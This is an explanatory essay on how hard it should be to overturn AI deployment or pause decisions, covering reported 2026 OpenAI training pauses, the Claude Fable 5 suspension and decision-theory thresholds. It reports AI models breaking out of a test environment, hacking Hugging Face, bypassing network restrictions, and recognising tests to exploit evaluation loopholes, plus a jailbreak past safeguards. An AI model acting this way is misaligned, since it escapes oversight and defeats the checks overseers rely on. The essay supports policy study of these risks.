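# How hard it should be to overturn an AI deployment or pause decision

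## What it means to overturn a deployment or pause decision

A deployment decision is a company's choice about whether to make an artificial intelligence (AI) model it has built available, and to whom. The users may be the public, a few selected customers or the company's own staff. A pause decision is a choice to stop or hold back a model's training, release or use, either for a fixed time or until some condition holds. Both kinds of decision are sometimes wrong and have to be overturned. The reversal threshold is the evidence, votes, authority, procedure and time required to overturn one.

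The threshold for overturning a deployment can be higher or lower than the threshold for overturning a pause (an asymmetric threshold). For example, a company could let one engineer take a model offline on a suspicion but require the whole board to bring it back, or it could do the opposite. Constitutions, appeal courts and drug regulators all have asymmetric thresholds.

### Four reversals

The most visible reversal is the withdrawal of a model that people already use, as happened to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The opposite reversal is the release of a model that the company had refused to release or had held back. OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra earlier in 2026 because of its ability to attack computer systems. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company released it in early September, first to a limited set of organisations and then to paying subscribers.

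Later that month OpenAI refused to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (Ayobami, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorization. Jain also said the bar is extremely high for models shipped to users, which suggests that refusing a release doesn't necessarily decide whether staff may use the model. Releasing GPT-6.1 Astra later would overturn the refusal, but releasing a retrained successor would be a new decision about a different model.

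The remaining two reversals are stopping work that had approval and resuming it after a pause. OpenAI did both in the summer of 2026. In July its models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a large repository of AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). On 25 September it paused training again. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

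Such a pause differs from a withdrawal because released products stay available. The September halt covered training, evaluation and any running of the newest models with access to outside tools, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. ChatGPT and the public API, which lets other firms' software use OpenAI's models, kept working. Work can also resume after a pause while part of it stays cancelled. The newspaper reported that OpenAI will never restart one training run, in which an AI agent had bypassed its network restrictions, and will begin a new one instead.

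Changing the rule behind a decision is different from any of these four acts. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These frameworks are company rules on which risks require which safeguards. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of changes to such documents, describes one developer whose framework originally barred the external release of any model that tests placed at "high" risk. The later version allows deployment once the developer has validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower, and the developer's changelog records the switch from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations." A model refused under the old version could be released under the new one even if nobody found fault with the refusal. A high threshold for overturning a decision therefore protects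 little if the rule is easier to change.

### Two errors, and why "hard to reverse" is not "cautious"

A false alarm means stopping or withholding a model that was safe enough to use. A missed danger means releasing or continuing to use a model that was not. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who must weigh these errors while AI systems improve quickly and evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Acting early can entrench measures that do not work, and waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm.

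Testing before release does not resolve the dilemma, and Bengio and colleagues report that it has become less reliable. Models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability can go unnoticed until the model is released. This is a reason to keep withdrawal easy, since some of the best evidence will come only after release. But a mistaken pause can last a long time because no evidence emerges to contradict it. An unsafe model in use tends to cause incidents, while a safe model that is withheld produces no record of the harm it would not have caused.

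People often treat "hard to reverse" as a synonym for "careful". Whether it is depends on which decision the rule protects.

| Decision that is hard to reverse | Error it protects against | Error it keeps in place |
|---|---|---|
| A release | False alarm: a weak report or a passing scare cannot remove a safe model | Missed danger: an unsafe model stays in use while the case against it builds |
| A pause | Missed danger: commercial pressure cannot restart unsafe work | False alarm: a safe model stays unavailable while the case for it builds |

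A rule that makes every decision equally hard to reverse, such as one requiring five votes out of seven, still favors whichever decision came first. This is called entrenchment, which means protecting a decision from later change whether it was right or wrong.

### What makes a reversal hard or easy

Seven features of a rule mostly determine how hard it is to overturn a decision: who may start a reversal, who bears the burden of proof, how high the standard of proof is, how many votes a reversal takes, how much time there is, what happens by default, and whether anyone can appeal.

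If nobody has the power to reopen a decision, it stands, however weak the reasons for it. In OpenAI's September incident, an automated monitor raised an alarm within fifteen minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later and stepped in. A company could let such reviewers halt a training run on their own authority or require them to persuade a manager first, which is slower even if the manager always agrees.

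The burden of proof is the duty to supply the evidence, and whoever bears it loses if the evidence falls short. OpenAI's stated condition for resuming training puts the burden on those who want to restart, because the pause continues until they can point to added safeguards. If the company had instead promised to restart unless its safety staff found a further fault, the safety staff would have borne the burden, and training would have resumed if tests were inconclusive.

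The standard of proof, which is a separate matter, sets how convincing the evidence must be. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. That is a severe standard. If the companies had asked only whether such help was more likely than not, the same results might not have led to any new safeguards. The wording of the standard also determines who can check whether it has been met. The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023), a menu of practices drawn up for the first global AI safety summit, recommends thresholds based on specific, testable observations, so that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. A threshold such as "when we are confident" does not meet this recommendation, because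 only the company can know whether it is confident.

The number of votes required to overturn a decision matters most when opinion is close. Suppose a seven-member committee approves a release by four to three, and new evidence then changes one approver's mind, so that four members want the model withdrawn. That is enough under simple majority, but if withdrawal requires five votes, the model stays deployed even though most of the committee thinks it is unsafe.

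A pause can end on a set date or be open-ended, and OpenAI's response to the July incident included both kinds. The company halted reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models close to deployment, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer while it carried out smaller evaluations.

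The default is what happens if nobody acts or the deciders cannot agree, and rule-writers easily overlook it. If a committee splits evenly on whether to extend a pause in training, the outcome depends on the default. The same split vote lets training restart if the pause has an expiry date, but keeps it stopped if the pause runs until a majority votes to end it. Releases have defaults too. If nobody acts, an ordinary release continues, but one that needs renewal every six months lapses.

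The last element is the right of appeal. For example, a firm that has built its product on a suspended model might ask an independent panel to review the suspension. Appeals can unintentionally bias a rule toward deployment. Customers notice immediately when a model disappears and have good reason to complain, but most of the people an unsafe release would harm don't yet know they would be affected. If appeals are open to "affected customers", the panel will in practice hear only the case for restoring the model.

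### Releases that nobody can take back

All seven features depend on a reversal being physically possible. For some releases it isn't, because of where the model's weights are. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains that they capture what the model has learned and fix how it prioritises different parts of its input. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

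The weights of a hosted model stay on computers that the company controls, so the company can withdraw the model from every user at once, within hours, by no longer answering requests. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what else a host can do after release: monitor use, limit how many requests a customer makes, revoke access, update safeguards and investigate abuse. Once somebody downloads the weights, the developer loses all these powers over that copy. The new holder can remove the safety training, combine the model with others or pass it on, and the developer may never learn of it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) draws its critical boundary here, when the weights become public.

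Taking the files down helps a little. Bengio and colleagues note that platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face can remove a model, which significantly hinders casual misusers. Determined ones will still find a copy that someone stored or posted elsewhere. The developer of an open-weight model also can only publish a fix and hope that people install it, whereas a host can push one to everyone.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call open-weight releases "one-directional", because a company can open a closed model later but can never close an open one. Their framework, which the Chinese developer Z.AI wrote jointly with the safety organisation Concordia AI, therefore recommends more conservative thresholds for concern in pre-release tests of open-weight models. This seems right, because no rule about withdrawal can correct a missed danger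 if the model can't be withdrawn, so all the caution has to go into the first decision. In 2023 the UK government gave related advice to deploy models in small or reversible ways before large or irreversible ones. Its stages run from internal use through public API access to open release, which it classed as irreversible. GPT-6 Astra's staged release followed part of this sequence but did not release the weights.

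There are good arguments for openness. Outside researchers can inspect an open model properly, hospitals or small firms can run it without sending data away, and for models too weak to be dangerous, these benefits may well outweigh the added risk. Withholding a model also achieves less when a similar one is already available. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones in early 2026. They describe a method that judges each release by its "marginal risk", the risk it adds to what already exists. They also give the main objection to this method, which is that small increases in risk, each acceptable alone, can add up to a large one.

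Hosted models are not perfectly reversible either. If someone steals the weights, a hosted model becomes an open one without anyone having decided to release it, although no theft had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025. Customers can also come to depend on a model, which makes switching it off disruptive even when it is technically simple. The UK government therefore advised companies to warn customers in advance that access might be reduced and to plan for the disruption.

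### Who should set the thresholds

In AI policy, "threshold" usually means something narrower than a reversal threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), an issue brief from an industry body, describes thresholds as predefined notions of risk that indicate when further action is warranted. A company may define one by the computing power used in training, by an estimate of likely harm, or, most commonly, by what the model can do. Whoever sets these thresholds has a large say in when a withdrawal or pause comes up for decision.

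In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts who should set thresholds. They invited 379 experts in autumn 2024, and 166 took part, rating statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The statement that companies alone should set thresholds scored −1.43, the lowest of all 98 statements. Having companies set them for now and governments later scored −1.03, and governments alone scored −0.42. Respondents were neutral about governments and companies setting them together (−0.03), but favoured panels that also include academics, civil society and affected people (+1.08). Concern about conflicts of interest explains much of this. Respondents agreed that such conflicts can influence the process (+1.54), and the statement they agreed with most was that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (+1.56).

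Respondents agreed less with statements about consequences. They mildly supported using capability thresholds to decide whether to roll back or shut down a deployed system (+0.71), and were less supportive of using them to decide whether to pause development (+0.50). The pausing statement also divided them more than almost any other. Support for a pause rose to +0.83 when the statement specified that a company had crossed a capability threshold and could not put adequate safeguards in place. The average response to a strict rule against deploying a system above a risk threshold was exactly zero, mainly because respondents distrusted current methods of estimating risk.

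These averages deserve some caution. About 127 people answered the question on who should set thresholds. Schuett and colleagues ran no significance tests, and they acknowledge that the questionnaire may have implied that thresholds are desirable. None of its thirteen questions covered how many votes a reversal should take or who could appeal against one. The answers also predate the incidents and pauses of 2026. Still, the gap between −1.43 and +1.08 is too wide to attribute to wording. Respondents split more sharply over whether open models should have separate thresholds. Those from the private sector leaned against the idea (−0.42), while everyone else leaned in favour (+0.52).

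## The suspension and return of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after its release. It allowed the model to return eighteen days later. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed both decisions. Neither had a published threshold or the outside verification that the surveyed experts wanted. The episode shows how much stopping a model and restarting it can differ when nobody has written a reversal rule in advance.

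### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to submit advanced models for government review before release. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) notes that the review is voluntary and that the order explicitly avoids licensing. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

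On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 to bypass its safeguards and give cybersecurity help it should have refused. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

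Accounts of Friday 12 June differ on how much notice Anthropic had. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get the company to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. A source familiar with the company told Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, that nobody had mentioned such a threat before. Only Anthropic's side gives the 90-minute figure, but on either account the company had less than a day.

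Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), or at about 5:30, according to Axios. Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if it failed to comply. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

The letter covered only foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic said it shut both models down for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from five senators, later repeated this explanation as fact, but it is the company's own account. If Lutnick had allowed a few weeks to build such a check, or if Anthropic had already had one, American users might not have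 lost access.

### Two accounts of the reasons

The government published neither the letter nor its reasons, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) pointed out. Reporters who obtained copies gave different accounts of the letter. Bloomberg's report, which News Times ran as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), said that Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Reuters reported that he cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models.

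Both reports can be right. One of the two legal grounds Lutnick cited applies only where there is an "unacceptable risk" of diversion to such users, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Lutnick seems to have stated that this risk existed, as the regulation requires, without giving the facts behind it. A customer soon went to court to dispute that the law extends that far.

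Officials made their case in interviews and on social media. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Sacks said that Amodei refused and that the government then acted "reluctantly" (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an outside analysis, also attributes the order to Anthropic's failure to do both immediately. Semafor reported that some in government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Nolan notes that the evidence for this was unclear and that Anthropic says officials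 never raised the suspicion with the company.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow, that other public models could do the same things without a jailbreak, and that it knew of no harmful result. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security firm and read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it, told Axios that the response "seems way out of line" with the report's contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

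Anthropic's account of verbal evidence and Sacks's account of a refusal could both be true. Officials may have described the jailbreak over the phone, and Amodei may have declined to withdraw a model based only on a description. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, argued in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that the two accounts are incompatible, but he is right that outsiders cannot settle the matter from public information.

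Anthropic's broadest complaint was that every safeguard in the industry has some narrow jailbreak, so if one is enough for a recall, new releases would essentially stop across the industry. That depends on the government's standard for a recall, which it never published. An official told Axios that other models did not count as national security threats because they fell short of the bar Mythos had set. If that was the standard, a narrow jailbreak would justify a recall only for a model as capable as Mythos, and most releases could go ahead.

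The government looked at how dangerous the model would be without its safeguards, while Anthropic looked at what this jailbreak had unlocked. The government's approach makes sense if one jailbreak is a sign that worse ones will follow. Anthropic's makes sense if safeguards tend to fail in small, separate places, as the company says it designed them to do.

### The way back

Within two days, officials had given two different conditions for ending the suspension. One official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps in a few weeks. Anthropic could do little to bring that about. Sacks wrote the next day that the administration wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak. The letter also listed a third route, which was to apply for an individual licence.

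On 18 June four House members from both parties asked Lutnick which criteria he would use to rescind the requirement, on what timeline, and who in the administration would decide. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked what the factual basis of the order was and whether Anthropic had seen it.

Technical staff from Anthropic met officials almost every day, a person close to the company told Reuters. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 back for more than 100 US institutions, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) first reported. He wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for those partners. He also restored access for Anthropic's foreign employees, but kept the restrictions on Fable 5. He reserved the right to change the list of institutions "at any time", according to Axios'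 *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

If the worry was who could reach the model, limiting access to a list of named institutions addresses it more directly than a better filter does. That could explain why the version with fewer safeguards came back first.

Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists the terms from a letter that Reuters saw:

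- Anthropic would look for security risks proactively and address them.
- It would cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models.
- It would report malicious activity to the government.

Lutnick added that he could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep these commitments.

These terms don't mention the jailbreak. The only public account of how Anthropic dealt with it is the company's own. Anthropic says it trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of Lutnick's department, tested both the earlier safeguards and the new ones. Anthropic reports that they found both extraordinarily strong.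 If that is accurate, the tests alone can't explain why the earlier safeguards justified a shutdown and the new ones a release.

Anthropic also announced four commitments of its own, most of which go well beyond repairing one fault in one model. It will give government evaluators earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, and tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks. It will also set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

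Some of that may be fair. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" for damaging the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*), and an agency that has lost trust in a company will want more than a patch. But a company can't prepare to meet conditions that officials decide on during the negotiation.

### How the two directions compared

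Suspending Claude Fable 5 was much easier than restoring it. The suspension took one signature and a report from another company, and Lutnick's letter came less than a day after Amazon's call. The return also took only Lutnick's signature, but it came after two weeks of talks for the selected institutions and eighteen days for everyone else, with a new safeguard, government tests and promises about models that did not yet exist.

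The suspension also shifted the burden of proof from the government to Anthropic. Before 12 June, Anthropic could release Fable 5 unless the government found a reason to intervene. Afterwards, the model stayed offline until Lutnick was satisfied. His licence requirement applied "until further notice", so if the talks had collapsed, Fable 5 would have stayed offline without the government having to prove anything more. The model's return, by contrast, is provisional. An arrangement like this guards against missing a real danger but does little to correct a pause imposed in error.

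Eighteen days is fairly quick, and a Commerce spokesman praised the department's speed. But Anthropic was valued at more than $900 billion and had regular calls with a cabinet secretary. A small developer under the same order might have waited much longer, because the procedure set no deadline for replies.

### A scale for rating jailbreaks

Part of the dispute arose because the industry had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which it is developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The levels are 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) and 4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the results:

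- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different offensive tasks the same technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated level 0 without further scoring. Capability gain is measured against the tools that exist at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw from December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw that month, when supposedly no other tool could, would rate as serious. The same result today would score zero, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. A good reason for suspending a model can therefore stop applying even if the model hasn't changed,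 and if a suspension relied on such a score, the jailbreak would need to be rescored as other models improved. Like any marginal-risk method, the scale can also miss small increases in risk that add up.

Assessors may raise the level above the one the total gives, for instance if no fix is likely soon, but they may never lower it. This makes the threshold slightly asymmetric, in favour of caution.

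The draft still suits its author's side of the argument. If Anthropic's tests are right and weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, the June jailbreak would score zero for capability gain and be classed as informational. The draft has no separate axis for the government's worry, which was that someone had got past the safeguards of a Mythos-level model at all. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary mitigations at once, but these need not include taking the model offline.

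The Frontier Model Forum has since proposed a rating system too. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares it to CVSS, the usual severity score for software flaws.

### What each side would have had to prove

In August the five senators asked the administration for the procedure that had been missing in June. They wanted notice, a chance for the company to present technical evidence, deadlines, standards for emergency action and a way to have a decision reconsidered. Such a rule would have had to assign the burden of proof. It could plausibly have required the government to justify the suspension and Anthropic to justify the return.

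| Point to prove | Who would bear the burden | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| The jailbreak gives attackers something they can't get elsewhere | Government | Anthropic's tests and Moussouris suggest otherwise; Commerce has published no findings |
| The danger could not wait for a fix | Government | An unproven suspicion of Chinese-linked use |
| A narrower order would not have been enough | Government | No explanation |
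| The new safeguard works | Anthropic | The 99% figure and CAISI's opinion, both as Anthropic reports them |
| Anthropic will handle the next jailbreak better | Anthropic | Commitments that nobody can test until there is one |

On the public evidence, the government would probably fail the first test if the standard were "more likely than not". It might pass if it only had to show that serious harm could not be ruled out, roughly the standard several companies applied to biological weapons in 2025. But Anthropic could not have ruled out serious harm on 30 June either, since it says making any model fully resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible. If a rule let the government suspend a model whenever it could not rule out harm, and required the company to rule out harm before resuming, Fable 5 would still be offline. Anthropic's warning about halting all new releases is much more convincing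 against a rule like that.

### The harm nobody can measure

Nobody knows what would have happened if Fable 5 had stayed online. The version that returned had a new classifier, so even a long period without attacks after 1 July would reveal little about the version Lutnick suspended. The decision to lift the controls doesn't show that imposing them was a mistake, because the safeguards and the company's commitments had changed by then. No one can tell whether Anthropic would have built the classifier as quickly without the order.

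The harm from the suspension is somewhat easier to see. Foreign customers lost a tool they were using, and a British MP, Al Carns, said hospitals and researchers in the UK were among them. The senators add that one Chinese AI lab's share price roughly doubled after the suspension, though that reflects what investors expected and doesn't show that customers switched. The government, however, may hold classified evidence that hostile actors had the jailbreak. Publishing it could show that suspending the model was reasonable on 12 June, but not that an attack would have followed without the suspension.

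## How much evidence each direction should need

A rule written before June 2026 would have needed to specify how probable danger must be before a model is taken down and how improbable it must be before the model is put back up. A single decision-maker who wants to minimize expected loss can calculate both thresholds with short algebra. A committee also has to vote, which raises further problems.

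### Two thresholds for one decider

Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous. Four costs matter, all in the same unit and all counted over the period until the next planned review:

- H is the harm if a dangerous model is in use.
- B is the benefit lost if a safe model is withheld.
- W is the one-off cost of withdrawing a model, such as the disruption to customers.
- R is the one-off cost of restarting, such as new tests and reconnecting those customers.

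Suppose the model is in use. Leaving it there has an expected loss of pH. Withdrawing it costs W for certain, and B as well if the model was safe, which makes (1 − p)B + W. Withdrawal is better when pH is the larger of the two, and this rearranges to:

Stop if p > (B + W) / (B + H)

Now suppose the model is offline. Keeping it there loses (1 − p)B, while restarting it costs R and risks pH. Restarting is better on this condition:

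Resume if p < (B − R) / (B + H)

Suppose B = 1, H = 99 and W = R = 0.5. A dangerous model then does 99 times as much harm as a safe one does good, and each switch loses half the benefit a safe model would provide over the whole period. The decider should stop a running model if the probability that it is dangerous is above 1.5%, and resume a paused one if that probability is below 0.5%. Between those thresholds, the decider should leave the model on or off, as it already is.

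Both figures are far from the 50% ("more likely than not") standard that would suit a model whose possible harm was no larger than its benefit. The caution in this example comes entirely from the size of H. If H falls to 1 and nothing else changes, the thresholds become 75% and 25%, which are centred on 50%.

The gap between the thresholds comes from switching costs. Its width is (W + R) / (B + H), so if those costs are zero, both thresholds equal B / (B + H), or 1% in the example. Switching costs favor keeping the current decision, rather than making the rule more careful. They raise the stopping threshold from 1% to 1.5%, which keeps a suspect model in use for longer, and they lower the resuming threshold from 1% to 0.5%, which keeps a probably safe model offline.

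The gap also depends on how long the decision will stand, because a one-off cost matters less over a longer period. If the period is ten times as long, with B = 10 and H = 990, the thresholds move to 1.05% and 0.95%. If R is larger than B, the resuming threshold is negative, and no proof of safety would justify restarting before the next review. Every extra sign-off and test adds to R, so a company that keeps adding them can make a pause practically permanent without deciding to.

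### What it takes to cross the gap

The decider updates p with Bayes' rule, multiplying the odds that the model is dangerous by how many times likelier the evidence would be from a dangerous model than from a safe one. Raising p from 0.5% to 1.5% takes a factor of about three. Even a test that isn't very good, flagging 90% of dangerous models and 30% of safe ones, is roughly that strong. A clean result from the same test divides the odds by seven, since 10% of dangerous models and 70% of safe ones pass. One flag could therefore be enough to take down a borderline model, and a clean second run could be enough to bring it back.

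The test provides less evidence if dangerous models can recognise it, which Bengio and colleagues say is becoming more common. Suppose dangerous models now pass 60% of the time. An alarm then multiplies the odds by only 1.3, and a clean result divides them by less than 1.2. Neither result moves p very far, so the first decision to deploy or pause tends to stand, even if the thresholds themselves are right.

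### When withdrawal comes too late

The stopping formula assumes that withdrawal prevents all of the harm. If it prevents only a fraction a, the threshold becomes (B + W) / (B + aH). With a = 0.1 and the other numbers unchanged, the decider should stop only if the probability of harm is above 13.8%.

Refusing the first release still prevents all of the harm, because nobody has copied or misused the model yet. Leaving launch costs aside, the company should release the model only if p is below 1%. If p is 5%, it should refuse to release the model, but it should leave the model in place if it has already been released. This uncomfortable result is why the company should be especially careful before release when recall works badly. For open weights, where a is close to zero, the stopping threshold rises above 100%, so recall is never justified.

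The 13.8% threshold is probably somewhat too high for a model that people have downloaded, because most of its benefits and dangers remain after a recall. If nine tenths of both remain, the threshold is 6%, which is still six times the level at which the company should have refused to release the model.

### The value of waiting to learn

So far the decider has acted once, on a fixed p, but often more evidence is on its way. Economists thinking about land worked out what this changes in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry, 1974).

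Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the simplest version. A planner can develop a tract of land now, or wait and decide in a second period. Development is permanent. At the start of the second period the planner learns θ, the unknown that determines how much good development does after subtracting the environmental damage. Write B₂(1, θ) for the second-period benefit with development and B₂(0, θ) for the benefit without it. The option value of waiting is:

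E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}] − max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}

The first term is the planner's expected payoff from choosing after seeing θ. The second is the expected payoff from choosing now, based on averages over θ. The difference is never negative, because choosing after seeing θ is never worse on average.

Publishing a model's weights resembles development, because nobody can undo it. With the same B and H and a p of 0.8%, releasing now has an expected harm of 0.79, while withholding the model for the whole period loses 0.99 of expected benefit. The company should therefore release if it has no prospect of learning more. But if tests lasting a tenth of the period would settle whether the model is dangerous, waiting for them loses only about 0.10 and avoids the harm altogether. The company should then release immediately only if p is below about 0.1%, a tenth of the earlier threshold.

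A positive option value justifies waiting only when it outweighs the loss from delay. At p = 0.05%, the expected harm of releasing is 0.05 and the loss from delay is still 0.10, so the company should go ahead even though the release is permanent. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) wrote *Quasi-Option Value* mainly to correct another economist, Freeman, who had confused option value with the net benefit of leaving land undeveloped. They also warn against the common practice in cost-benefit analysis of replacing each unknown with an average and then deciding as if the average were certain. This always understates the case for keeping an option open.

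Fisher also points out that waiting has option value only if the decider learns something. Halting training for two weeks can be worth a lot if engineers use the time to test the model. If everybody just waits for the news coverage to fade, the company loses the benefit of continuing and learns nothing about the model.

The 1974 result covers all-or-nothing choices and cases where benefits rise in proportion to how much one builds. Later economists doubted that it held much more widely. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher argue in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (2002) that it does, and that the real exceptions are special cases of little practical importance. This matters for staged releases, where the question is how many people should get access, not just whether to release.

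### Why the two thresholds move apart

Option value applies to switching in either direction. Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, studied a firm whose product's price moves at random. An idle firm should start producing only when the price exceeds its running costs plus the interest on the cost of entering. An active firm should shut down only when the price falls below its running costs by more than the interest on the cost of leaving. Between those two prices, the firm keeps doing what it was doing, which economists call hysteresis. Dixit found that this range is wide even when the costs of entering and leaving are small, because a firm that switches also gives up the chance to see what the price does next. Dixit (1992), in *Investment and Hysteresis*, offers this as a reason firms tolerate long periods of operating losses before they close.

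The same thing happens in the AI example. Suppose again that a conclusive answer will arrive after a tenth of the period, and that the decider can stop now or wait for it. A decider who stops now loses W, and also loses R and a tenth of B if the model turns out to be safe. The expected total loss is 0.5 + 0.6(1 − p).

The expected loss from leaving the model on depends on how fast a dangerous model causes harm. If the harm builds up evenly, a tenth of H occurs before the answer comes, and withdrawing the model then adds a loss of W, so the expected loss is 10.4p. If all of the harm could happen at once, the expected loss is 99p. Comparing these losses with the loss from stopping the model gives the middle column below. The same reasoning for an offline model gives the last column.

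| What the decider expects | Stop above | Resume below |
|---|---|---|
| No further evidence | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| An answer soon, with harm that builds evenly | 10% | 0.9% |
| An answer soon, with harm that could all come at once | 1.1% | 0.1% |

The stopping threshold is three times the resuming threshold in the first row and about eleven times in the other two, which is Dixit's widening range. The speed of the harm matters most. A model that gives slightly bad advice to many people can stay up while engineers investigate, but one that could help somebody carry out a single devastating attack should come down before the investigation. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 within a day of Amazon's call is much easier to defend if officials feared a single large attack than if they feared a gradual rise in petty hacking.

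Research can be an exception to Dixit's pattern. Weeds (1999), in *'Reverse Hysteresis'*, models a firm with a research project whose outcome is unpredictable. The firm should still start late, but it may do best to abandon the project early, sometimes while its expected profit is still positive. A training run is more like a research project than a factory, so a developer's own interest may not always keep a doubtful run going.

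### A pause can be hard to undo too

A pause often keeps options open, as is usually assumed in option-value arguments, but it can also cause permanent losses. The OECD notes in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis that the costs of a policy can be as irreversible as the damage it prevents, and gives the example of spending on equipment with only one use, such as fishing boats. Similarly, a developer that has reserved computing power for a training run can't recover the months it sits idle, and customers who rebuild their products around a rival's model may not return.

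The more serious objection is that use itself produces evidence. Fisher and Hanemann accept that the case for some development is stronger if a decider can learn about an irreversible step only by taking part of it. But they ask whether the information comes only from development, and how much development it takes. Someone has to drill a few exploratory wells to learn whether there is enough oil off California to be worth extracting. But botanists can study whether wild plants have medical uses without anyone clearing the land, and Fisher and Hanemann think most environmental decisions are more like the plant example.

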